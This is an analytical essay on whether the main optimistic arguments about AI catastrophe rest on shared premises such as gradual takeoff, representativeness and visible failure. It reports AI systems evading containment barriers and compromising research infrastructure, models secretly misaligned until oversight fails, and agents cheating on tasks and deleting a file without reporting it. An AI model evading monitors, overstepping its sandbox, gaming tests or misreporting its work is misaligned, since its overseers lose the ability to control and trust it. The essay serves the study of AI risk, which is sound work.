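# Do the Main Optimistic Arguments About AI Catastrophe Rest on the Same Premises?

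## The case for catastrophe, four replies to it, and what a shared premise is

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of human population, wellbeing or control, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies disagree widely about how likely one is. People who think it unlikely often give one or more of four reasons: developers will learn from their mistakes as they release new systems; AI that learns from human data will end up with acceptable aims; many AIs will keep one another in check; and AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

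Someone who finds each of these four reasons fairly convincing is justified in feeling very secure only if the reasons are separate. If all four depend on the same assumption about how AI will develop, an error in that assumption weakens them all.

### The standard case

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has written out the argument that the four reasons answer. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave an outline of it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and a fuller version with two co-authors followed in 2024 as AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. Shortened, it runs as follows:

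1. Developers build AI that is at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and substantially better at some.
2. At least some of these systems pursue goals, meaning that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others.
3. The goals are wrong: a world that satisfied them would be about as bad for people as extinction.
4. The systems are competent enough to get their way against human resistance.
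5. So, unless people take special action to prevent it, the future will probably be catastrophic.

One reason to expect step 2, that the systems pursue goals, is commercial. A system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective saves its owner the labour of planning, so companies have an incentive to build one. Training may also produce such systems even if nobody intends it.

Grace offers several reasons for step 3, the wrong goals. Nobody has a full description of what any person or group wants. Most goals give a system reason to gather knowledge, resources and power, so even goals that look compatible with human ones can come into conflict with them. Goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later are easy to find. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. Even if someone found a good goal, no known procedure would reliably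 give it to a system, because many goals fit the same finite set of training examples.

Step 4 has two routes. AI might destroy humanity rapidly, either because it can already design very powerful technologies or because it improves itself until it can. Or AI systems might gain control of the future gradually, without any sudden change, by accumulating money and influence more easily than people can because of their abilities.

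AI Impacts describes the whole case as "suggestive but not watertight", and Grace herself has objections to most of the steps. In her slides *Will AI end everything?*, she also asks how much of the world's thinking work will serve bad futures and how much will serve good ones, and guesses that 14% will serve the bad goals of AI agents. That figure is a share of work, not a probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead divides the case into six premises and gives more attention to why an AI with faulty objectives would seek power.

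### Four replies

The reply from learning is most common at the AI companies. Its proponents argue that developers release stronger and stronger systems, fixing what goes wrong before each new release (a practice called iterative deployment), so they will have long practice at getting the goals right before any system could overpower people. This reply disputes step 3, the wrong goals. Its proponents accept that early systems may have the wrong goals but deny that systems will still have them when step 4 comes true.

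Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training gives AI acceptable goals. On this view, a system that learns from human writing and feedback picks up roughly human aims, and no special breakthrough is needed. This directly contradicts step 3. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend a similar view in "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which he thinks is much too low.

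According to the reply from mutual checks, many AIs with different owners and goals will compete, and those that would lose from a takeover will help people prevent it. This is an objection to step 4, the power to overcome resistance, because an AI attempting a takeover would always face resistance from other AIs as well as people.

The last reply is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into real use by people and organizations, takes a long time. On this view, people will be slow to let AI make consequential decisions, so even very capable systems will go for years or decades without much power in the world. This reply also attacks step 4. Its best-known source is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Slow diffusion is first on the list of claims that AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* sets out to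 rebut. The list also includes the doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful or possible thing, which is a separate argument against step 1.

Someone can accept one of these replies and reject another. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to iterative deployment and in the same passage warns against assuming "alignment by default" from current training methods. So the replies are separate arguments with different conclusions, and any overlap must lie in their premises.

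### Takeoff

The most obvious place to look for an overlap is assumptions about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers have used "fast" and "slow" takeoff to describe at least four things: how long the period lasts, whether progress jumps during it, when it starts, and whether one group or many go through it.

The replies depend most visibly on how long takeoff lasts. A gradual takeoff lasts years, and many people see weaker dangerous systems before the strongest ones arrive. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the practical difference in its textbook with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify before they had a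 fix ready.

Estimates of how long takeoff will last also depend on what they measure. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly AI's effects on the world grow). Davidson's best guess is that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will take less than a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. Someone could accept that guess and still expect hospitals and courts to take far longer to change how they work.

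Continuous progress has no jumps, but it can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the confusion between continuous and slow progress, uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new pattern of growth, which would show up as a sudden step either in what AI can do or in how quickly that improves. Guns are its example of continuous progress. The earliest were worse than crossbows, the arquebus was better in some respects and worse in others, and muskets and rifles came later. Progress sped up dramatically in the industrial revolution, but without a jump. Nuclear weapons are its example of discontinuous progress, because a fission chain reaction does not occur until several breakthroughs are in place together. Powered flight also came suddenly, partly because there are few stages between not flying and flying, and partly because so few people were working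 on it.

The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This process need not involve a jump, though many people assume it does. If weak AI speeds up research a little and stronger AI speeds it up more, progress can accelerate smoothly and still become extremely fast.

When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast it goes, though the word "slow" leads people to confuse the two. Raemon complains about this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. A smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because in the smooth case AI helps develop AI all the way up, while in the sharp case it helps only near the end. A policymaker who hears "slow takeoff" may therefore think the problem is distant when the speaker means nearly the opposite.

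The absence of jumps does not settle whether one group or many go through takeoff. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* tabulates what various writers expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, expects both a jump and a single project that gets massively ahead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects neither. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects no jump but still expects a single dominant project, because a small lead can grow into a large one when progress is quick. So anyone relying on mutual checks needs to show more than smooth progress.

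Christiano proposed a measurable test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. "Slow" therefore refers only to the order of the two doublings, and even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval without precedent in economic history.

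*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI may develop without any jump and still fail it, if AI is a negligible part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI-driven output grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3%. Once AI-driven output is an eighth as large as the rest, total output will double within the next year, because the eighth becomes ten eighths. Yet total output has grown by only about 27% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI grew smoothly. The test therefore measures impact on the economy, and is a poor guide to whether engineers had time to study one system before they built the next.

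### Shared premises

Grace and Young (2024) warn in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that their ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. It is fair to suspect the same of a list of optimistic arguments.

A premise is a claim an argument needs, whether or not its author states it. A shared premise is one that two or more arguments need. Authors rarely list what they take for granted, so we have to test whether an argument needs a given premise. We do this by supposing the premise is false, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the argument still holds, holds in a weaker form, or fails.

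OpenAI has come close to testing its own reasoning this way. It writes that in a continuous world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In a discontinuous world, the only thing to do is to practise for the decisive moment, and safety lessons come from treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as the company did when it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. Most of the case for learning by release therefore depends on continuity. The premise about how AI progresses also affects who has to prove what before a release. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement tips it toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

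In such a test, the argument from learning depends on whether people have time to respond, which continuity alone does not guarantee. A sudden jump in progress would threaten the argument, but so would smooth progress if the whole takeoff lasted six weeks.

An argument can depend on a premise logically or evidentially. It depends logically when the conclusion does not follow without the premise. It depends evidentially when the conclusion could follow without the premise, but the evidence for the conclusion comes from conditions where the premise held.

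Suppose two witnesses testify that a bridge was closed on Tuesday, but neither went near it and both read about the closure in the same newspaper. Their agreement is little more evidence than a single report. Both testimonies depend evidentially on the newspaper, because they lose their support if it was wrong, even though neither witness mentioned it and the bridge may have been closed anyway. Now suppose a detective reasons that a suspect cannot have crossed the river because the bridge was the only way over and it was closed. This inference depends logically on the closure, because it fails if the bridge was open.

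The evidential kind is easier to miss, and a defender may sincerely deny it. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, Belrose flatly rejects the idea that the case for easy control depends on future AI being anything like a language model (a system such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text). Belrose says the arguments hold as long as developers align the system by white-box optimization, which means adjusting its internal workings directly instead of only rewarding and punishing it from outside. This may be right as a claim about logic, but the confidence that such optimization produces good goals may come from experience with language models. To the extent that it does, we would have much less reason to believe the conclusion for a very different kind of AI, even if the reasoning still held.

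When an argument fails in this way, its conclusion could still be true. The bridge may have been closed after all, and a world without gradual progress might avoid catastrophe for some other reason. The trial measures only how much support the argument still gives its conclusion.

The optimistic arguments may share one or more of three premises. The gradual-gain premise is that capability rises slowly enough for people to notice, understand and respond to each step before the next. The representativeness premise is that the AI that could cause a catastrophe will resemble today's language models in the ways that matter for safety. The visible-failure premise is that dangerous tendencies cause noticeable, survivable failures before they cause a catastrophe, and that people act on those failures. None of the three guarantees the others. For example, capability could rise slowly while a dangerous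 tendency stayed hidden, or everyone could see a failure without anyone changing course.

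## The argument that developers can learn from mistakes as they deploy

Engineers rarely get a new kind of machine right on the first try. They build one, see what breaks, change the design, and build another. Proponents of the argument from learning think AI developers can work the same way, as long as each system is only somewhat stronger than the last and its mistakes do limited damage.

### What its proponents claim

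OpenAI has made this case repeatedly since 2023. An early version appeared that February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the thinking work a person can.) The company argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for it well without real-world experience. It proposed "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", so that people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

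OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published two months later, gave a more practical reason, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." Testers cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do with a system. OpenAI therefore releases each system to gradually more people through its own services, where it can watch for misuse and make changes. The company also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. If so, a developer that stops building more capable models also loses some of the means of making them safe.

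By 2025 OpenAI was writing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", at least if progress is continuous. But it also said that if a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, the company might test it in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. So the argument does not require a public launch every time, because a few dozen employees using a system under supervision can also find its faults.

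OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), extended the idea to society as a whole in *Our principles*. He wrote that people need to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He denied that this was OpenAI's only safety strategy, and expected that the company would at times have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further.

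Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader argument that does not depend on the good conduct of any one company. In a 2019 online discussion, he said he expected machine learning researchers to "actually solve the problems" instead of patching them with fixes that stop working as systems grow. Another participant objected that the field does patch its problems. The participant's example was image generation, where researchers had moved to a method that produced beautiful pictures but left out whole categories of image, and then spent years on partial remedies. Shah replied that this had hurt nobody, because people wanted pretty pictures and got them.

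Shah thinks that whether people fix a problem depends on how bad it is and how strong the evidence for it is. In his view, developers keep releasing biased systems because they judge the harm to be smaller than the benefit, even though nobody thinks they have solved bias. He doubts that anyone would ignore compelling evidence that any system above a certain size would kill everyone. He said the long-term dangers are very bad but not obviously real at present. If they are real, he expects better evidence to arrive in time and people to then take them seriously.

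This prediction about motives is fairly plausible, but its weak point is the word "anyone". A second critic pointed out that one careless group is enough to build something dangerous, and that some people will ignore any evidence. Another participant replied that this matters mainly if a single group can leap ahead of everyone else, and that Shah was talking about a world without such leaps. Shah agreed, and said he would side more with the critic if takeoff were sudden.

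### One turn of the loop

Learning from deployment is a loop in which a developer releases a system, observes a failure, diagnoses the cause, fixes it, and carries the fix over to the next system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one pass through this loop.

OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around the barriers meant to contain it. None of the existing tests had caught this behaviour. OpenAI withdrew access and looked for causes. One cause was that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews the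 whole course of a task, since a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even when each looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

This is good evidence that the first four steps can work. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth, because OpenAI tested the repairs on the same model that had failed. On 20 July 2026, the day it published this account, OpenAI also shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the dates.

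Each step also has a requirement. Releasing the system makes sense only if people will survive whatever goes wrong. Observing and diagnosing require a failure that someone can see and trace to a cause. The fix has to work on both the system that failed and a stronger one, and be ready before the stronger one arrives.

So the argument from learning logically depends on all three premises. If failures aren't visible, developers have nothing to learn from. If earlier models aren't representative of later ones, the lessons may not apply, and if capabilities don't grow gradually, the lessons come too late. OpenAI partly concedes that lessons may not transfer, since its 2025 statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

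### How many generations arrive before the fix

This argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose a company releases a system on 1 January and discovers a dangerous fault that same day. The fix takes four months, so it is ready on 1 May.

If a new generation arrives every twelve months, the next is due the following January. The fix is ready before then, leaving the engineers eight months to test it and build it into the new system.

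If a new generation arrives every month, three successors appear, on the first of February, March and April, before the fix is ready. The fix also comes too late to play any part in training the fourth successor, which arrives on 1 May. Engineers who studied the first generation have to hope that their fix works on this fifth generation.

The problem gets worse if every generation has a new fault. A single team that needs four months to fix each one will have faced twelve faults by the end of the year and fixed three. Hiring more teams stops the backlog from growing, but even if a new team starts on each fault the day it appears, the four newest and strongest systems will always have unfixed faults.

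Whether the loop works depends on the ratio between the time a fix takes and the time between generations. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a fast takeoff need not break the loop. With both twelve times faster, a fix takes about ten days and the generations are a month apart. But some of the work will not speed up. Suppose that two of the original four months were spent watching how people used the system. Faster engineering cuts the other two months to five days, but the watching still takes two months, and two new generations arrive in the meantime. The parts of the loop that depend on the outside world are the hardest to speed up, and they are also the ones OpenAI has praised most.

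Developers can also change the other side of the ratio by waiting. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, and warned in 2023 that later systems might need longer. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It paused again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to need more pauses.

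These pauses support the argument, since they show a leading company slowing down in response to a failure. But a pause on one model can shift much of the work to others. In August, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on its new Astra model, and over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class work had lost.

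### The first critical try

Even unlimited time between generations would not answer Yudkowsky's objection. He argues that at some point developers will switch on the first system that could overpower them. He calls this the "first critical try". If the system's goals are wrong, nobody will survive to diagnose the mistake. Developers therefore have to get it right the first time, having practiced only on systems that could not overpower them.

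John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, generalised the point in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He grants that trying things and fixing what goes wrong works well in most fields. If it works for AI too, he argues, people will probably survive more or less whatever safety researchers do. The danger is therefore concentrated in scenarios where this approach fails, and he thinks researchers should prepare for those.

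Learning from mistakes can fail if takeoff is fast or if an AI conceals its aims. Wentworth is more interested in more ordinary failures. If people reward a system for results that look good to them, they also reward it for hiding whatever would look bad. They may also not know what to ask. For example, someone might request a design for a fusion generator and get one that works, but never think to ask whether a neighbour could easily turn it into a bomb.

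This seems right as advice on where to direct research, but it is incomplete as an argument against optimism because it doesn't indicate how probable the bad worlds are. Shah could accept every step and still think they are few. However, the argument casts doubt on the common inference that the loop will keep working because it has a long record of successful repairs. We should expect to see such a record whether the loop always works or works only until the first critical try.

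How much a gradual takeoff helps against Yudkowsky's objection depends on what might go wrong on the critical try. One possibility is that the system has no hidden plan but behaves badly in a situation unlike any in its training. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats this as the fundamental challenge of alignment, observing that smarter systems work with higher-level concepts and in less familiar surroundings, so the values they learned in training may not carry over. Small steps help here because if the critical system is only slightly stronger than one that people have watched for a year, its situation will probably be only slightly new.

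If the system does have a hidden plan, deploying it gradually may reveal little about that plan. Suppose a bank clerk is waiting to be given the keys to the vault. The bank can watch the clerk handle petty cash for ten years and learn almost nothing about what the clerk would do with the keys, and promoting the clerk more slowly does not help much. One of Shah's critics made the same point about laboratory testing, which is fine as long as the systems cannot break out of the laboratory and do not realise that they are being watched. Small steps would still help if weaker systems misjudged their chances and acted too early, but that assumes dangerous failures do in fact show themselves.

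### Using each generation to control the next

Pope and Belrose have a reply that would remove the critical try. They argue that people would face the first dangerous system with help from the previous generation of AI. Each generation that people can control helps them control the next, so "this process can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability". The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If people can control today's systems, and controlling any generation lets them control the next, then they can control every generation.

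In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepted the argument on the condition that each generation of AI can ensure a fairly strong form of alignment in its successor. Developers might achieve something weaker. With enough monitoring and auditing, they might keep the next generation from causing a catastrophe and get a great deal of useful work out of it without giving it the right goals.

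This weaker kind of control does not obviously carry over. Greenblatt imagines that every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned, and turns on people once it has tasks that are extremely hard for a human to oversee. Until then, each generation works hard under supervision, and everyone concludes that the method works. Developers then reach a generation whose work nobody can check, and the only help available is from AIs that would also turn on people if given the chance.

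Even the strong form needs a high success rate, as a second invented example shows. Suppose AI passes through twenty generations, and each handover has an independent 99% chance of passing on good aims. The chance that all twenty succeed is about 82%. To keep the total risk of a failed handover to 1%, each would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. These figures apply only to failures that go unnoticed, because people could repeat a handover if they noticed it had failed.

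Sam Marks, also an AI safety researcher, agreed that there are reasonable hopes for a chain of this kind. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but he thought there was no concrete proposal, with an argument that it would work, for getting from there to much smarter systems. Without one, he saw no justification for putting the risk of failure below 1%, and he guessed that this was his largest disagreement with Pope and Belrose. His objection seems fair, because an induction needs an argument for the step from one case to the next, and showing that each generation can help does not show that it will help enough.

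Greenblatt saw more promise in a limited version, in which AI of roughly human ability does the research that makes stronger AI safe. Such AI is fast, cheap and easy to copy, so it might get through decades of research quickly. He still thought that systems with exactly human abilities would carry a substantial risk, for example 15%, of existential catastrophe through misalignment, because developers would run enormous numbers of them at high speed. Another participant objected that other AIs would meanwhile be building more dangerous systems, so both kinds of work would speed up. Nobody knows whether a lasting safety solution takes less total effort than building an uncontrollable AI, but Greenblatt replied that if it does, safety research might still succeed first.

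Carlsmith has worked on the same idea, which he calls "AI for AI safety". In a 2025 essay, the eighth in a series on solving the alignment problem, he lowers the standard that each generation of AI has to meet. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares worry that AI will end up with inhuman drives, and that even slightly wrong values lead to disaster when a superintelligence pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith accepts much of this, but he argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, not one they could trust to run the universe. An AI with odd motives might do that reliably enough. People find many image classifiers dependable even though they make mistakes no human would make.

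Carlsmith thinks that if the first AIs that can transform research follow instructions about as safely as current models do, that may be enough to get a great deal of alignment research out of them. This first step is more believable than Pope and Belrose's because it requires safe conduct only over a limited range of ability, rather than control at every level. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument offers no extra comfort about AIs that only pretend to be aligned, and that developers must still get the rest to behave well in new conditions on "the first safety-critical try". He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and wants people to get out of that situation quickly if they ever get into it.

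OpenAI now plans to do something of this kind. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki wants it to work on alignment. He also reports that the company mainly checks what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, and that its tests suggest this method is becoming less reliable. This bears on Greenblatt's condition, because checking each handover is becoming harder as the company prepares to depend on such checks.

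### What survives a fast takeoff

Suppose now that the gradual-gain premise is false, and the whole takeoff lasts two months.

Learning from public use fails almost completely, because two months is too short for a widening series of releases and far too short for society to understand and integrate each level of capability, which is what Altman wants it to do. Shah's argument also fails, because he expects people to act once the evidence is good enough, and in two months the evidence would hardly have time to circulate.

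The loop inside a company is weaker but still works to some degree. Employees can find a fault in days, and AI can help repair it. But a two-week pause like the one OpenAI made in the summer of 2026 would take up about a quarter of the takeoff, unless all other developers paused too. A company that pauses alone lets its rivals gain two weeks on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company now wants AI developers to agree on shared limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold.

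That proposal departs considerably from the readiness to release that Brundage criticised in 2025. It also makes the argument less dependent on luck, because developers who agree to wait can make an otherwise fast takeoff gradual. But it is still only a proposal, and as Constantin points out, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply. Pachocki also believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

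The plan to have each generation control the next is also weaker in a fast takeoff, though it may be weakened less than the rest. It depends on how much safety research AI can do in the time available, and that amount grows as AI speeds up. But if people must confirm that each generation is sound before they trust its work on the next, they can check very few generations in two months. If they skip this step, they are relying on the unverified handovers that Greenblatt warned about.

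Developers would keep what they learned before the takeoff began, including monitoring tools, training methods and the habit of stopping when something goes wrong. But the value of these lessons would depend almost entirely on the representativeness premise, because developers would have little time to find out whether methods that worked on the old systems also work on the new ones.

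## The argument that training on human data makes AI aligned by default

Developers would need less trial and error if new AI systems started out with roughly the right aims. Proponents of alignment by default think they will, because people express much of what they value in the text that today's language models learn from.

### From human text to a helpful character

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. To predict how a nurse will answer a frightened patient, or how a swindler will write to a widow, the model needs more than grammar. It also needs some internal representation of what each of them wants and what most people would think of it. After pretraining, it can continue a text in almost anyone's voice.

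Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and tasks with results they can check. After this second stage, the model usually responds as a helpful and honest assistant. Developers do not have to create this character from nothing, because the text the model first learned from already contained many examples of helpful and honest people.

The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, calls this good character an attractor, a state to which a system tends to return, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. If that is right, developers only have to get a model close to good character, and small mistakes in training will mostly correct themselves. In support, agarriga observes that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning (training by reward for success). The classic arguments led people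 to expect that this would produce alien goals, but models have become better at doing what their developers intend.

Confidence in the idea varies. The earlier post *Alignment By Default* gives it only about a 10% chance. In Oregon State University's profile *The conscience of AI*, Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%. His 2023 essay with Belrose, "AI is easy to control", gives a similar figure of 1%.

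In the essay, Pope and Belrose claim that human values are easy for a network to learn, that developers can adjust a network directly, and that they can repeat experiments on identical copies. Only the first claim obviously needs human text, so a new kind of AI might undermine that claim without affecting the other two.

### Learning values and caring about them

Pope and Belrose argue that human values are easy to learn because they cannot be very complex: nearly everyone in a society shares and understands its values, and children learn them within a few years. Science, they say, can grow far more complicated because people divide it among specialists. They infer that an AI that learns morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral as it gets more powerful". *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply, quotes both the argument and this inference.

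The argument depends heavily on alignment coming first. As Pope later put it, an AI that becomes steadily better at learning will be aligned before it can destroy civilization by itself. This claim doesn't specify how many months or years before.

Soares (2023), *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that Pope and Belrose confuse understanding what people want with caring about it. He says nobody ever doubted that a capable AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them desires that used to have that effect. People then invented birth control. They understood how it would affect the number of their descendants, but that number was never what they cared about. Soares expects that the things an AI cares about will match human wishes while its abilities and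 options are narrow, but will stop matching once its abilities and options widen.

If he is right, the good conduct of today's models is weak evidence that more capable models will behave well. Similarly, squirrels have not invented birth control, but that is not evidence that smarter squirrels wouldn't.

Pope replied that evolution and machine learning are different processes with different causes, and that it makes little sense to draw conclusions about one from the other. He also said that Soares had misread the essay. He and Belrose had meant that a network can easily learn values and connect them to its decisions, not just know about them.

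This answers the charge of confusion, but it does not show that the values a model has learned about guide its decisions. Pretraining alone does not make that connection, because a pretrained model has also learned what swindlers want and will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a nurse's reply. Whatever makes the model act on one set of values rather than the other has to come from the second stage of training, and tests of current models give mixed evidence on whether that stage succeeds.

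Soares also imagines developers training an AI to think exactly as the mathematician John von Neumann would. The AI might reason, as von Neumann would in its place, that it is plainly not human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them. An AI that thinks like a human but has different motives could reach quite inhuman conclusions.

The claim about values depends on the representativeness premise. An AI that learned mainly from physics simulations or from playing games against itself could become very capable before it encountered anything like kindness, which would reverse the order that Pope relies on. A system that begins with human text and then learns mostly by reinforcement falls in between, and developers are moving toward such systems.

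### Adjusting the network directly

Parents and animal trainers can influence a brain only indirectly, through reward, punishment and example, but developers can change a neural network directly. The network consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A method called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on its training tasks, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If *L* is the error and *η* a small step size, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

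This is what Pope and Belrose mean by white-box optimization. Soares misread the term as a claim that people understand what goes on inside the network, and answered that research into this is slow. He added that such understanding would probably help people build stronger AI before it helped them align it. Pope replied that gradient descent gives better control than rewards and punishments from outside, even if the person using it has no idea how the network works. Byrnes would like everyone to drop the terms "white box" and "black box". He grants that developers can see and adjust every weight, but points out that it might still take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

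In the boldest use of the claim, Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent will tend to remove the plan, because the circuitry used for plotting could do useful work instead.

Gradient descent weakens the plotting circuitry only if more plotting makes the network worse at its training tasks. If the plot takes up a thousandth of the network, and reusing those connections would lower the error slightly, long enough training will remove it. But a plot may be little more than a stored aim used by the network's ordinary planning machinery, in which case removing it would free almost none of the network's connections.

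An aim of this kind might even improve the score. *Some quick thoughts* gives the counterexample of an agent that wants something unrelated to humanity and understands that it must do well in training to get it. Gradient descent will make such an agent better at scoring well without changing its goal. So the argument works against plots that waste resources but not against those that use few, and nobody has shown which kind training would produce.

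Byrnes argues that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain necessarily overwriting it. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knows that it isn't doing so. Byrnes guesses that brains edit desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, secret desires in people are poor evidence about networks that gradient descent trains from end to end, and his doubt applies mainly to AI that forms desires as a brain does.

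Some experimental evidence also supports adjusting networks directly. As agarriga reports, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained detectors to find signs of lying in a model's internal activity, then used the detectors to decide what to reward. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. They never updated the detectors during the training, so the model could have learned to fool them, but apparently it did not. The result is encouraging, though it comes from one artificial setting and from a language model.

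### Repeating experiments on copies

Pope and Belrose point out that AI developers can restore a system to exactly the same state, change one thing, and run it again in as many simulated situations as they like, without the system adapting to the tests. A psychologist who tries something on a patient cannot reset the patient before trying something else.

Byrnes objects that this is true only of systems that stop learning. Today's language models keep the same weights while they work. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to keep changing as it thinks, as a brain does. Once such an AI does anything, even reading a newspaper, it is no longer quite the system that its developers tested, so their results are invalid or at least open to question.

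Belrose replied that developers can include the learning in the test by letting the AI learn for a while in various environments and seeing what happens. Belrose granted that this kind of learning is less stable, but said the instability would harm abilities as well as aims. Anyone who expects it to harm aims much more, in ways nobody would notice during testing, needs a specific argument. Another participant thought the newspaper example was too strong. If researchers had studied a person for a year with full access to the person's mind, their predictions would still have some value after the person read a newspaper.

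Byrnes mostly accepted this about newspapers, but he thinks the right comparison is with how a person's values can change over years. He expects companies to want generalists that can learn any job, because there are too many combinations of specialties to train for in advance. Each copy would keep learning in its own part of the economy, and no standard test would cover all the ways it had changed.

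Belrose's answer works for short periods, but it has limits. Suppose a company has one month to test a thousand copies of an AI. Together the copies accumulate about 83 years of experience, but no copy has more than a month of it. The company would learn a great deal about what the AI is like after a month, but nothing directly about what it is like after two years. Running the tests 24 times faster would fit two years into the month, but only in a simulated world, because real customers and colleagues would still act at normal speed.

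### How well current models behave

The optimists' best evidence is that language models are mostly well behaved. In agarriga's view, it is very hard to make them dishonest or evil through instructions alone, and the best-known examples of dishonesty come from situations that seem to call for it. In one test, a model playing a stock trader gets a tip about a coming merger, a warning about insider trading and a reminder that everyone is counting on it, and it buys the shares. To agarriga, this looks like a subordinate doing what the boss wants without being told. The rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when instructions strongly encouraged it and fell to nearly 0% when they strongly discouraged it.

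A commenter on *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* offered a counterexample. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 impossible programming tasks, it cheated 35% of the time, even though its instructions were to report such tasks and not to write code that merely passed the tests.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Each model's score is the share of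 its runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
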